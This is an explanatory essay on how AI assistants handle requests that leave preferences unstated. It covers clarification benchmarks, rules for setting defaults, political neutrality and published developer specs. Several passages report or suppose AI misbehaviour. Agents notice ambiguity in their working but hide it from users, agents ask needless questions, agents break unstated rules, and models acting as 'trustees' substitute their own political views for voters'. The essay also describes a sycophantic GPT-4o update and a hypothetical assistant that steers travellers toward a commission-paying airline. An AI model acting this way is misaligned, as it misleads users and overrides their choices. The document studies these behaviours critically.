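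Agents solved 40 per cent of the tool-use tasks when the goal stayed unclear and 80 per cent when they had the full request. Those who learned the goal a tenth of the way through solved 78 per cent, but the figure fell to 50 per cent for those who learned it 30 per cent of the way through and 39 per cent for those who learned it 70 per cent of the way through. Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly. It still helped slightly at the halfway point, but by the end agents did worse with it than without it. According to the abstract, any answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but the detailed results don't support this. On code repair, agents who learned the goal 90 per cent of the way through solved 71 per cent of tasks, against 46 per cent for those who never learned it. The samples are small, and the tool-use figures for goals come from only 18 combinations of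 model and task.

In 300 further sessions the agents could choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, with the first question coming on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, with the first question coming on average 50 per cent of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash again never asked.

An assistant booking a ticket has to ask any questions before it pays. It should check an unclear destination before it searches, but it might do better to ask about refunds after the search, when it can tell the traveller what a refundable ticket costs.

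### Noticing that there is something to ask

An assistant has to notice that a request has more than one reading before it can judge whether a question is worth asking. As the programming tests showed, a model may choose the same reading every time, so its own answers don't reveal that another exists.

In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Martell and colleagues (2026) tested this on data-science tasks, in which an agent builds a model to predict something from a table of data. In 51 tasks they hid which column the agent should predict. For example, a request to predict the number of bicycle rentals became a request to predict a "value", and the data now held two unlabelled columns that could each fit the request. In 61 other tasks they left the target clear but removed the description of how they would score the predictions. They gave agents each task in its original form, in the ambiguous form, and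 in the ambiguous form with permission to ask one question of under 50 words.

The five agents predicted the wrong column in 39 to 63 per cent of tasks without that permission, and in 2 to 24 per cent with it. Some identified the problem but carried on. Gemini 3 Flash mentioned the missing target in its working in 64 per cent of the ambiguous runs, yet none of its final answers invited the user to correct its choice. No agent did so in more than 4 per cent of its final answers.

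The agents were much less likely to notice that the scoring method was missing. At least 91 per cent of each agent's runs showed no sign that it had noticed, even in the working. Unlike two mysterious columns, a missing scoring method doesn't look odd in a prediction task, because there is a customary one to use. An assistant is therefore least likely to ask about the choices for which it has the strongest habits.

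Stoisser and colleagues also gave agents the original, complete tasks to count needless questions. They used one instruction that simply allowed a question, and another that told agents to ask only if they could not otherwise solve the task and said that needless questions would count against them. The table shows how often each agent asked when the scoring method was missing and when nothing was missing.

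| Agent | Allowed to ask: method missing | Allowed to ask: nothing missing | Told to ask sparingly: method missing | Told to ask sparingly: nothing missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 33% | 70% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 95% | 16% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 79% | 87% | 0% | 5% |

Most of the agents asked nearly always or hardly ever, depending on the instruction, and it made little difference whether the task was ambiguous or complete. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception, especially on the tasks with two columns. When told to ask sparingly, it asked in 94 per cent of the ambiguous two-column tasks and none of the complete ones. The general conclusion that agents can't tell when to ask is therefore too strong for that model.

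Newer models have not solved the problem. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some requirements unsaid. On requests for information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question 23 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 12 per cent, and no other model exceeded 5 per cent. Of the 609 questions the models asked, only 24 per cent concerned something the user had left out, and 53 per cent something she had already said. Agents that succeed may also have guessed when they should have asked. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), where agents had to pick out an item on a website, the researchers reviewed 44 successful runs by two agents. In 38 of them, at least two items still fitted the request when the agent chose.

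*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, on 48 tasks in 20,160 runs. When the goal was missing, agents finished only 14 per cent of tasks, partly because some stopped to ask and got no reply. When an unstated rule was missing, such as a ban on opening certain files, they finished 78 per cent, as many as with complete instructions, but every finished run broke the rule. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would have raised full success from 13 to 37 per cent where the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3 per cent where the rule was. A user would still want an agent to check before opening the files, though it is harsh to blame it for breaking a rule that nobody mentioned.

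The software that connects a model to its tools also affects how often agents ask the user. Huang and colleagues tried four such programs. Agents asked in 27 per cent of the underspecified runs with one program and in 9 to 11 per cent with the others. Those differences were larger than the ones between models.

Developers can train agents to get better at asking for clarification. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 86 per cent of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84 per cent of all cases. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given instructions without training asked about every request or asked questions that were too vague. They instead rewarded a model during training for questions whose answers made the correct result more likely, and for asking when a label marked the request as ambiguous. Whoever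 supplies those labels has to judge which gaps in a request deserve a question, and the model learns from that judgment.

### Who writes the questions?

Even a well-trained assistant chooses which points to raise, and the cost rule is a reason not to raise those that matter little to the user, though they can matter a great deal to someone else. By the figures above, the assistant shouldn't ask about the airline, because a wrong guess loses each traveller 18 seconds on average. But all the guesses together decide which airline gets the passengers. An assistant whose developer earned a commission could consult the traveller carefully about price, refunds and airports, and still send her to the airline that pays the commission.

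Raising a point can also influence the user's choice. A traveller who had not thought about emissions will probably consider price and time, but if the assistant mentions emissions, she may feel she ought to choose the greener flight.

The assistant then has to name some options. "Would you like the direct flight for €210 or the one with a stop for €120?" leaves out the cheapest flight and the train. When the user answers "direct", both she and the assistant treat this as her decision. In the sepsis experiment, physicians who saw a list of treatments chose the listed ones far more often than unaided physicians did, and a question that names options also gives the user a short list. The wording matters too, since the assistant can describe the same pair of tickets as "€60 more for a refund" or "€60 less if you don't need a refund".

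An open question, such as "What matters to you about this flight?", names no options, but the traveller then has to find out what is available. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone, treats this as a fault when the options are already on the agent's screen. Dong and colleagues limit their agents to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions because an agent can't calculate a question's value without a fixed set of answers. The agent therefore has to write the answers as well as the question.

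Even a sensible question can make the result worse. *PersonaCUABench* describes a failure in which an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four attempts failed. The original request succeeded without a question. Real users may also give an answer because someone asked them for one.

### Users who would rather not choose

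An employer who wants to avoid setting a default for the savings plan could require every employee to tick yes or no. Sunstein and Thaler say that this "has a strong paternalistic element". Many employees would rather not choose, and the requirement overrides that wish. It also affects enrolment. In research that Sunstein and Thaler cite, more employees joined when they were required to choose than when they had to opt in, but fewer than when enrolment was automatic.

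Their label is open to question, because an employer that demands an answer only to avoid responsibility isn't trying to make anyone better off. The employee can still complain that she has to do work she didn't want. The complaint is stronger against an assistant, because people use one largely to avoid such work. A traveller who says "Book me a flight" and gets five questions may reasonably feel that the assistant has handed the job back to her.

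The assistant can make its questions optional by adding "or shall I choose?" This respects the user's wish, but the assistant still needs one default for when she says yes and another for when she doesn't reply. Suppose it is booking her a flight. If it waits for an answer, she may miss the flight, and if it books after an hour, it has chosen for her. Both policies are defaults, though waiting may be better for an expensive ticket and booking for a cheap one.

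### What is left after the answers

Suppose the traveller answers all three questions that pass the cost rule. Each answer picks one option out of three, so the 243 possible bookings fall to 9, which differ only in airline and emissions. Two more questions would leave a single booking, but they would take two minutes and save about one minute.

That is a large reduction, and it covers the points where a wrong guess would hurt her most. She is also least likely to have a preference among the nine remaining bookings, so if asked more questions, she would often make up an answer on the spot. Her answers need interpretation too, since "not too expensive" could rule out the direct flight or only the business-class seat.

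An assistant that asks the user still has to choose which points to raise, which options to name, how to order and word them, and what to do if the user doesn't answer or doesn't care. It also can't ask about a point it never noticed. The choices it makes in asking usually do the traveller less harm than a wrong booking, because she can see the question and reply that she would rather take the train.

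## What rule should govern the choices that remain?

The traveller's answers leave nine possible bookings, and the assistant still has to buy one. Other requests leave more open. Suppose a user types "Recommend a quick dinner" without mentioning a diet, a budget or a country. The assistant could suggest a chicken stir-fry or the same dish with chickpeas.

People have proposed at least six rules for such choices. The table shows what an assistant would do under each one if the lowest-emission flights cost €5 more than the others, and if 70 in 100 people who ask for a quick dinner would rather cook the chicken.

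| Rule | Flight to Berlin | Quick dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what this user, or most users, would have chosen | the airline she usually flies, or the most popular one | chicken, unless her past requests suggest otherwise |
| Choose what serves the user best | the most punctual airline | whichever dish is healthier for her |
| Follow convention | the route's usual carrier, whatever its emissions | whatever people commonly cook where she lives |
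| Prefer the morally cautious option | the lowest emissions | chickpeas |
| Balance the sides | no clear answer, since she needs only one ticket | both dishes, side by side |
| State the assumption and make it easy to change | any of the nine, with a note on what she can still change | either dish, with the swap explained in a line |

### What most people would have wanted

Courts have long experience of filling gaps in contracts. A buyer and a seller may agree on a price for steel but forget to specify where the seller should deliver it. A court will often supply the term that most parties would have wanted. If 80 of every 100 pairs of traders want delivery to the buyer's warehouse, making that the default saves effort because only 20 pairs have to write their own clause, instead of 80 under the opposite default. Similarly, an assistant that suggests chicken to everyone makes 30 people in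 100 ask again, whereas suggesting the other option would make 70 ask again.

Choosing the default that most people prefer ignores how much each person stands to lose. If 98 people in 100 would slightly prefer the stir-fry with peanuts and the other two are cooking for a guest with a peanut allergy, peanuts are a bad default.

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner raised a different objection in their 1989 article *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*. They argued that a court should sometimes fill a gap with a term the parties would not want, which they called a penalty default, to give the parties a reason to speak up. In American commercial law, for example, a court will supply a reasonable price if a contract for goods omits one, but it generally won't enforce a contract that omits the quantity. The parties can state the quantity much more easily than a court can work it out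 afterwards.

They read an English case, *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), the same way. A mill stood idle because a carrier delivered its broken crankshaft late, and the court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits, which he had no reason to expect. A miller with a lot at stake therefore has a reason to warn the carrier, who can then take more care or charge more.

An assistant that refused to buy any ticket until the traveller named a price limit would be using a penalty default on her. Such a default works only on people who know the rule. Traders know the law or can hire someone who does, but a traveller who gets a non-refundable ticket because she never mentioned refunds may learn the rule only when she tries to cancel. A penalty default seems better suited to the developer, which knows its own rules and which airlines pay it a commission. Its assistant could list those airlines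 last unless the developer told the traveller about the commission.

Ayres and Gertner also separated defaults that suit most people from defaults that a court tailors to the particular parties. Tailoring takes a court a lot of work, but it takes little for an assistant that can read years of the user's emails. If a user has asked for vegetarian recipes ten times, chickpeas are a better guess for her than chicken, whatever the other 70 people want. Without such a record, the assistant has to follow the majority's preference or use a different rule.

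### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have a similar argument about representatives. A delegate votes as the constituents would, while a trustee votes for what the constituents need. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, telling the voters of Bristol that a representative owed them "not his industry only, but his judgment". Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested language models in each role in *From Delegates to Trustees*.

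They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans and asked four models how each person would vote on a series of policies. Some policies, such as raising immigration, divide experts. Others, such as cutting carbon emissions, have the support of most experts. In the delegate role, the model predicted the person's vote. In the trustee role, it scored how well off the person would be after a "yes" and after a "no". In one version it gave a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods, and the researchers added the scores up as

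*U* = *u*₀ + α*u*₁ + α²*u*₂ + … + α⁵*u*₅,

then cast the vote with the higher total. A value of α near 1 gives the distant future almost as much weight as the present.

This weight can decide the vote. Suppose a model scores a carbon tax for one voter at 40, 45, 55, 65, 70 and 75 over six periods, and scores no tax at 55 in every period. With α = 1, the tax wins 350 to 330. With α = 0.5, it loses about 91 to 108.

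Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without mentioning a voter. The table shows how often the votes on contested policies matched that view.

| Model | As delegate | As trustee, weighted to the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 62% | 73% |

Support for more immigration rose from 59 per cent to 92 per cent when the models judged the voters' long-term interests. The shifts were largest for Republican and low-income voters. So a developer that tells its assistant to do what is best for the user may largely be telling it to follow the assistant's own opinions.

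On policies where experts agree, the trustee role moved votes towards the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100. Fulay and colleagues count this as a benefit, but every model already agreed with the experts on these policies. The models may have moved towards their own view again, and the experiment can't show whether they would follow experts they disagreed with. The voters were also imaginary, so nobody could check whether a model had judged their interests correctly.

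A defender of the trustee can restrict the role to points on which nearly everyone agrees, as Hausman did with his rules of thumb about what is good for people. The assistant could then choose the most punctual of three similar airlines. Choosing dinner is harder, because the chickpeas may be better for a user with high cholesterol and worse for one who can't digest them, and the assistant usually doesn't know whether the user has either condition.

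### Doing what people usually do

Lieber's servant went to the family's usual butcher, and an assistant can likewise do whatever is customary, which makes it predictable. OpenAI (2025) gives predictability as a reason for including defaults in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. For example, a user who asks for code may want a detailed explanation or just a program that runs. OpenAI thinks that working out which from general principles every time would be impractical and would make the model's behaviour less predictable.

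When defaults are predictable, people know when to speak up. A vegetarian in a country where most people eat meat knows that a request for a "quick dinner" will probably get her chicken unless she mentions her diet, and she is used to mentioning it, as a meat-eater would have to in a mostly vegetarian town. But few travellers know which airline people usually take to Berlin, and even fewer people know how analysts usually weight farms in a statistical study. In such cases the assistant can follow a convention that the user doesn't know to expect.

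A convention may also be bad, and assistants that follow it can help keep it going. A defender of following convention might answer that changing what people eat for dinner isn't the assistant's job, and that customs change when enough people ask for something else. This answer holds as long as people choose for themselves. It gets weaker as more of them accept the first suggestion without thinking, because the custom then reflects what earlier assistants suggested.

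### Moral caution

Some advocates for animals and the climate think that when a user has stated no preference about food or travel, an assistant should choose the option least likely to do serious harm rather than follow custom. It would suggest a chickpea stir-fry, explain why, and offer a chicken version to anyone who asked. For a holiday, it would propose going by train before suggesting a flight.

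Their argument holds even without certainty that eating chicken is wrong. If there is a fair chance that the suffering of farmed animals matters a great deal, and users lose little by seeing chickpeas first, then wrongly suggesting chickpeas is a smaller mistake than wrongly suggesting chicken. The effect also adds up across users. If a million people a day ask for a dinner idea and the chickpea default changes what 1 in 20 of them cooks, that is 50,000 meals a day.

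Critics object that this imposes contested values on people who only wanted a recipe. Advocates reply that defaulting to chicken does too, because it gives no weight to the animals' interests. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks chicken is the neutral choice, but, like Carolyn's argument in the cafeteria, it doesn't settle which food to put first.

People also disagree about what caution requires. A devout Muslim might want the assistant to leave out pork and wine, and a doctor might want it to make sure pregnant women get enough iron. Advocates can answer that their rule concerns harm to others, whereas an adult who drinks wine with dinner mainly affects herself. This difference is important, but someone who thinks that chickens' interests count for very little won't accept that a chicken is one of the "others".

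OpenAI has a general reason for staying out of such questions. If it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). OpenAI's example is a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan without opening with ethical questions. But this reason applies to a user who has stated what she wants, and the assistant can't use it to decide what to suggest to the person who only asked for a quick dinner.

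Moral caution is most convincing as a way to break ties. Hardly anyone wants higher emissions for their own sake, so if two flights suit the traveller equally well and cost the same, the assistant can pick the cleaner one at no loss to her. If the cleaner flight costs €5 more, the assistant is spending her money mainly to benefit other people, and it should probably ask her first or at least tell her. The choice of dinner is not a tie for the 70 people in 100 who would rather have chicken.

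### An account that every side finds fair

An assistant can book only one flight for a trip, but it can include several views when it explains a carbon tax. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a test for such explanations. He first rejects the idea that an assistant should never change anyone's mind. A developer could train for this by measuring people's voting intentions before and after a conversation and penalising any change, but the resulting system might hide good arguments or even lie to avoid persuading anyone.

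Stray instead proposes "maximum equal approval". The developer surveys people on each side of a dispute and asks them whether an answer fairly includes their view alongside the others. It then picks the answer with the highest approval rate among those that all sides approve of equally. Suppose it surveys supporters and opponents of the carbon tax about four accounts.

| Account of the tax | Supporters who call it fair to their view | Opponents who call it fair to their view |
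|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 25% |
| B | 20% | 20% |
| C | 55% | 55% |
| D | 60% | 70% |

Account A is one-sided, and B satisfies hardly anyone. Among the accounts that both sides approve of equally, C has the highest approval, so it wins under Stray's definition. But both sides prefer D to C. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously, and D wins on that wording because at least 60 per cent of each side approve of it. The second wording seems better, since nobody gains when the developer rejects an account that both sides prefer.

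The test has advantages. Developers already train models to predict which answers people will rate highly, and Stray thinks they could train one the same way to predict each side's approval. The test also doesn't require them to treat all opinions as equally good. Stray derives fairness from the equal dignity of the people who hold the opinions, and he expects readers to change their minds when one side has much better arguments.

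Someone still has to decide who the sides are, which Stray calls perhaps the most challenging part. He estimates that a developer can survey only three to five groups per question. He doesn't want assistants to hedge every mention of a round earth, but he would have them include the arguments for a flat earth if the user believes in it. An adversary could also exploit the test by filling the training data with a rare opinion to make it look common. On the most bitter disputes, even the best answer might win approval from only 20 per cent of each side, because partisans tend to see bias in the most careful reporting.

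The choice of which sides to survey also matters for the carbon tax. If the developer surveys only the tax's supporters and opponents, both groups may approve of an account that leaves out the rival bill on car standards. Stray expects people who care about accuracy to withhold approval from answers that omit important evidence. But they can do so only if they notice the omission, and they have little reason to complain when the missing fact embarrasses both sides.

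*Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, a post in the newsletter Free Systems, suggests offering users a menu of viewpoints instead. The user first gets an answer that aims to be neutral, then can ask for one from an openly labelled viewpoint, such as a libertarian one. The post describes a working prototype and three ways to build the idea into a chatbot. The assistant could invite the user to see other viewpoints after its answer, show two side by side, or have her choose one before she starts.

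The main alternative is an assistant that guesses the user's politics from her history and quietly adjusts its answers. The post warns against this, citing an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model so eager to agree with users that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It also cites research by its author with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, in which Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans the reverse, but both groups liked neutral answers best.

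Someone has to write the menu. The post proposes that political groups could help write the viewpoints that represent them, or that anyone could publish one in an open marketplace. The developer would then have to rank the entries, which again raises the question of which comes first. People may also ignore the menu or always pick their own side. For dinner, where the options are familiar and the stakes are small, the assistant could serve the same purpose with one line offering a vegetarian, a cheap and a high-protein version.

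### Saying what it assumed

An assistant can follow any of these rules and also tell the user what it assumed. It might say, "I chose the lowest-emission flight that suited you, which cost €5 more. You can switch until six o'clock." Or it could give the chicken recipe and add that chickpeas work just as well and take less time. The user then knows there was a choice and can correct a mistake with one short message.

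This works only while the user can still change something, for example while the airline holds the fare. The assistant also has to choose which assumptions to mention, just as it has to choose which questions to ask.

Disclosing a default also doesn't cancel its influence. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that a biased model can still sway people's political decisions when they know about the bias. So stating the assumption helps, but the assistant still needs a rule for choosing the default. If two assistants explain themselves equally well but one starts with chicken and the other with chickpeas, their users will probably still cook different dinners.

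### Eight approximations of neutrality

Fisher and colleagues compare eight techniques that bring an assistant closer to neutrality on political questions. They judge each by whether it gives people useful information (utility), avoids harm (safety), is easy to interpret (clarity), treats viewpoints impartially (fairness) and leaves the user in control (agency). The table applies the techniques to the question of whether the carbon tax is a good idea.

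| Technique | What would happen | What it lacks, in Fisher and colleagues' judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | utility, agency |
| Avoidance | It explains how the tax works instead | clarity, agency |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all the reasonable views | safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels its answer as biased | safety, fairness |
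| Uniform neutrality | It gives everyone the same kind of answer, whoever they are | agency |
| Reflective neutrality | It leans the way the user leans | safety, fairness |
| System transparency | It answers as usual, and the developer publishes its general lean | safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | It has its own lean, and other assistants have different ones | safety, clarity |

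No technique meets all five standards. Five leave the user in control but fail on safety, while three pass on safety but take control away from her. This conflict comes partly from how Fisher and colleagues define the terms, because an assistant that gives people whatever view they want will sometimes give them a harmful one. They also gave each technique yes-or-no ratings and did not measure the trade-offs.

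Uniform neutrality comes closest, but an assistant could meet it by giving everybody the same slanted answer. An environmentalist and her neighbour would read the same account of the tax under uniform neutrality, while under reflective neutrality, which is nearly the opposite, each would read an account that suited them. Telling an assistant to be neutral therefore does little to specify how it should answer.

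For system transparency, Fisher and colleagues suggest a "Political Nutrition Label" that would break a model's political lean into parts, such as its economic and social views, and describe likely sources of that lean, such as the training data. They propose separate labels for different countries and languages but leave open who would decide what goes on them.

They also tested which techniques models already use. They first decided what a good response to each kind of question would be, such as several viewpoints for a question of political opinion and a plain answer for one about how to vote. The largest part of the test used 150 political questions in 20 phrasings, then added versions in which the user expressed a left-leaning or right-leaning view. GPT-4o labelled the responses, and two people who checked a sample agreed with 75 per cent of the labels.

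GPT-4o came closest to the researchers' standard among the four models in the main comparison. It gave several viewpoints on 99.3 per cent of the political opinion questions and a plain answer to 88.6 per cent of the questions about voting. DeepSeek's R1 took a side on about 21 per cent of the opinion questions and Llama 3.3 on about 8 per cent. GPT-4o also judged the answers, so its own scores are somewhat suspect. All four models date from early 2025 or before.

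The human rights results depend heavily on the standard used for scoring. Fisher and colleagues took 48 statements from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights and decided that each needed a direct answer, without balancing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored badly because it gave several viewpoints on 68.8 per cent of them and avoided another 16.7 per cent. Many people would agree that an assistant shouldn't present slavery as an open question. But the Declaration also includes a right to paid holidays, which is more controversial. Before an assistant can follow a rule of balance, someone has to decide which questions the rule covers.

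### One default and many users

A human adviser's habits rarely matter beyond their own clients. Suppose 1,000 travel agents each serve 100 undecided travellers, and each agent has a favourite among three airlines, chosen independently. Each airline would usually get between 30 and 36 per cent of the 100,000 travellers, because the agents' habits largely cancel out. If one assistant serves all 100,000 and always picks the same airline, that airline gets everyone. No traveller is worse off than she would be with an agent who had the same favourite, but the other two airlines lose all these customers.

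A shared habit is also harder to notice. A client whose travel agent always books the same airline may find out when a friend with a different agent flies with another. If the friend uses the same assistant, their bookings won't reveal the habit. Airlines, food companies and political campaigns also have much more reason to try to influence an assistant's default than one agent's, because the default affects so many people. But a tester can check one assistant far more easily than 1,000 agents, and the developer can correct a bad default for everybody at once.

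Competition between assistants would restore only some of the variety. Suppose four assistants share the market and each independently favours one of the three airlines, with each airline equally likely. Only 36 of the 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations include all three airlines, so there is a 56 per cent chance that at least one airline gets none of the undecided passengers. Real assistants' favourites are unlikely to be independent, since models from different companies often shared a default in Hou and Tang's puzzles. Fisher and colleagues likewise conclude that a politically balanced range of assistants doesn't yet exist, because most current models lean liberal.

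More variety would help airlines and the public debate more than it would help the individual user, who usually asks one assistant. Stray also worries that people would pick assistants that agree with them. He adds that no company can work out in advance the right moral stance on every issue in every country. He mentions research in which models gave different answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to when asked in Armenian and in Azerbaijani. An assistant with many users will face countless questions its designers never considered, so he concludes that "the defaults must be right" in each product, however many products there are.

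### What developers prescribe

OpenAI calls a default its model's "best guess" at what to do when nobody has specified a preference. According to its March 2026 explanation of the Model Spec, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, users can change some defaults, such as tone, just by the way they write, while others, such as objectivity, need an explicit instruction so that the assistant doesn't drift towards a user's politics because of a few hints. OpenAI also commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue, which should stop an assistant from choosing an airline for its commission.

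OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that it made the change because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part explains how models should use past conversations and other context to understand what people want. OpenAI also added defaults on following social norms and supporting people's ability to choose for themselves.

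The new Spec comes closest to the trustee when it discusses what users might want on reflection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the Spec's warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that she could regret it, but it must not treat its prediction of her later opinion as a decision she has made. Mowshowitz reports that when a request is ambiguous, the model should cover every reading if it can and ask for clarification as needed.

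OpenAI's document therefore relies mostly on what this particular user would have chosen, with convention as a fallback and explicit correction as a safeguard. It adopts only the trustee's duty to raise a consideration. Mowshowitz complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases, and the quick dinner may well be one.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies less on rules. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. The version published in January 2026 combines a careful reading of the user's wishes with a strong preference for conventional behaviour. On contested political questions, Anthropic wants Claude to behave like a mediator or a civil servant, giving balanced information in neutral terms and generally keeping its own opinions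 on divisive issues to itself. Claude should also be able to state a position in terms that the people who hold it would endorse, which is close to what Stray's survey measures. Anthropic warns against false balance where the evidence is clear. The constitution also includes some moral caution, listing the welfare of non-human beings among the values Claude should weigh.

The US government has a narrower standard for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under guidance from December 2025, these models should be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily see them, as *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* reports. This provision concerns developers' intent, so an unintended lean would not violate it.

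Models also don't always follow the published rules. When OpenAI tested its own models against the Spec, compliance ranged from 72 per cent (GPT-4o) to 89 per cent (GPT-5 Thinking), with the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87 per cent. The rules keep changing, too. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, so the October 2026 rewrite was the fifth in under fourteen months.

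These principles partly settle how to book the flight to Berlin. An assistant that follows either document would look for the traveller's usual airline in her records and tell her what it had booked. If she has no usual airline, and three carriers offer the same flight at the same price with the same emissions, the general principles don't favour any of them. The developer could have the assistant pick one at random for each traveller, which would divide the passengers roughly evenly. Or it could have the assistant choose by a criterion such as punctuality, which would be slightly better for the travellers and would send all of them to the same airline.
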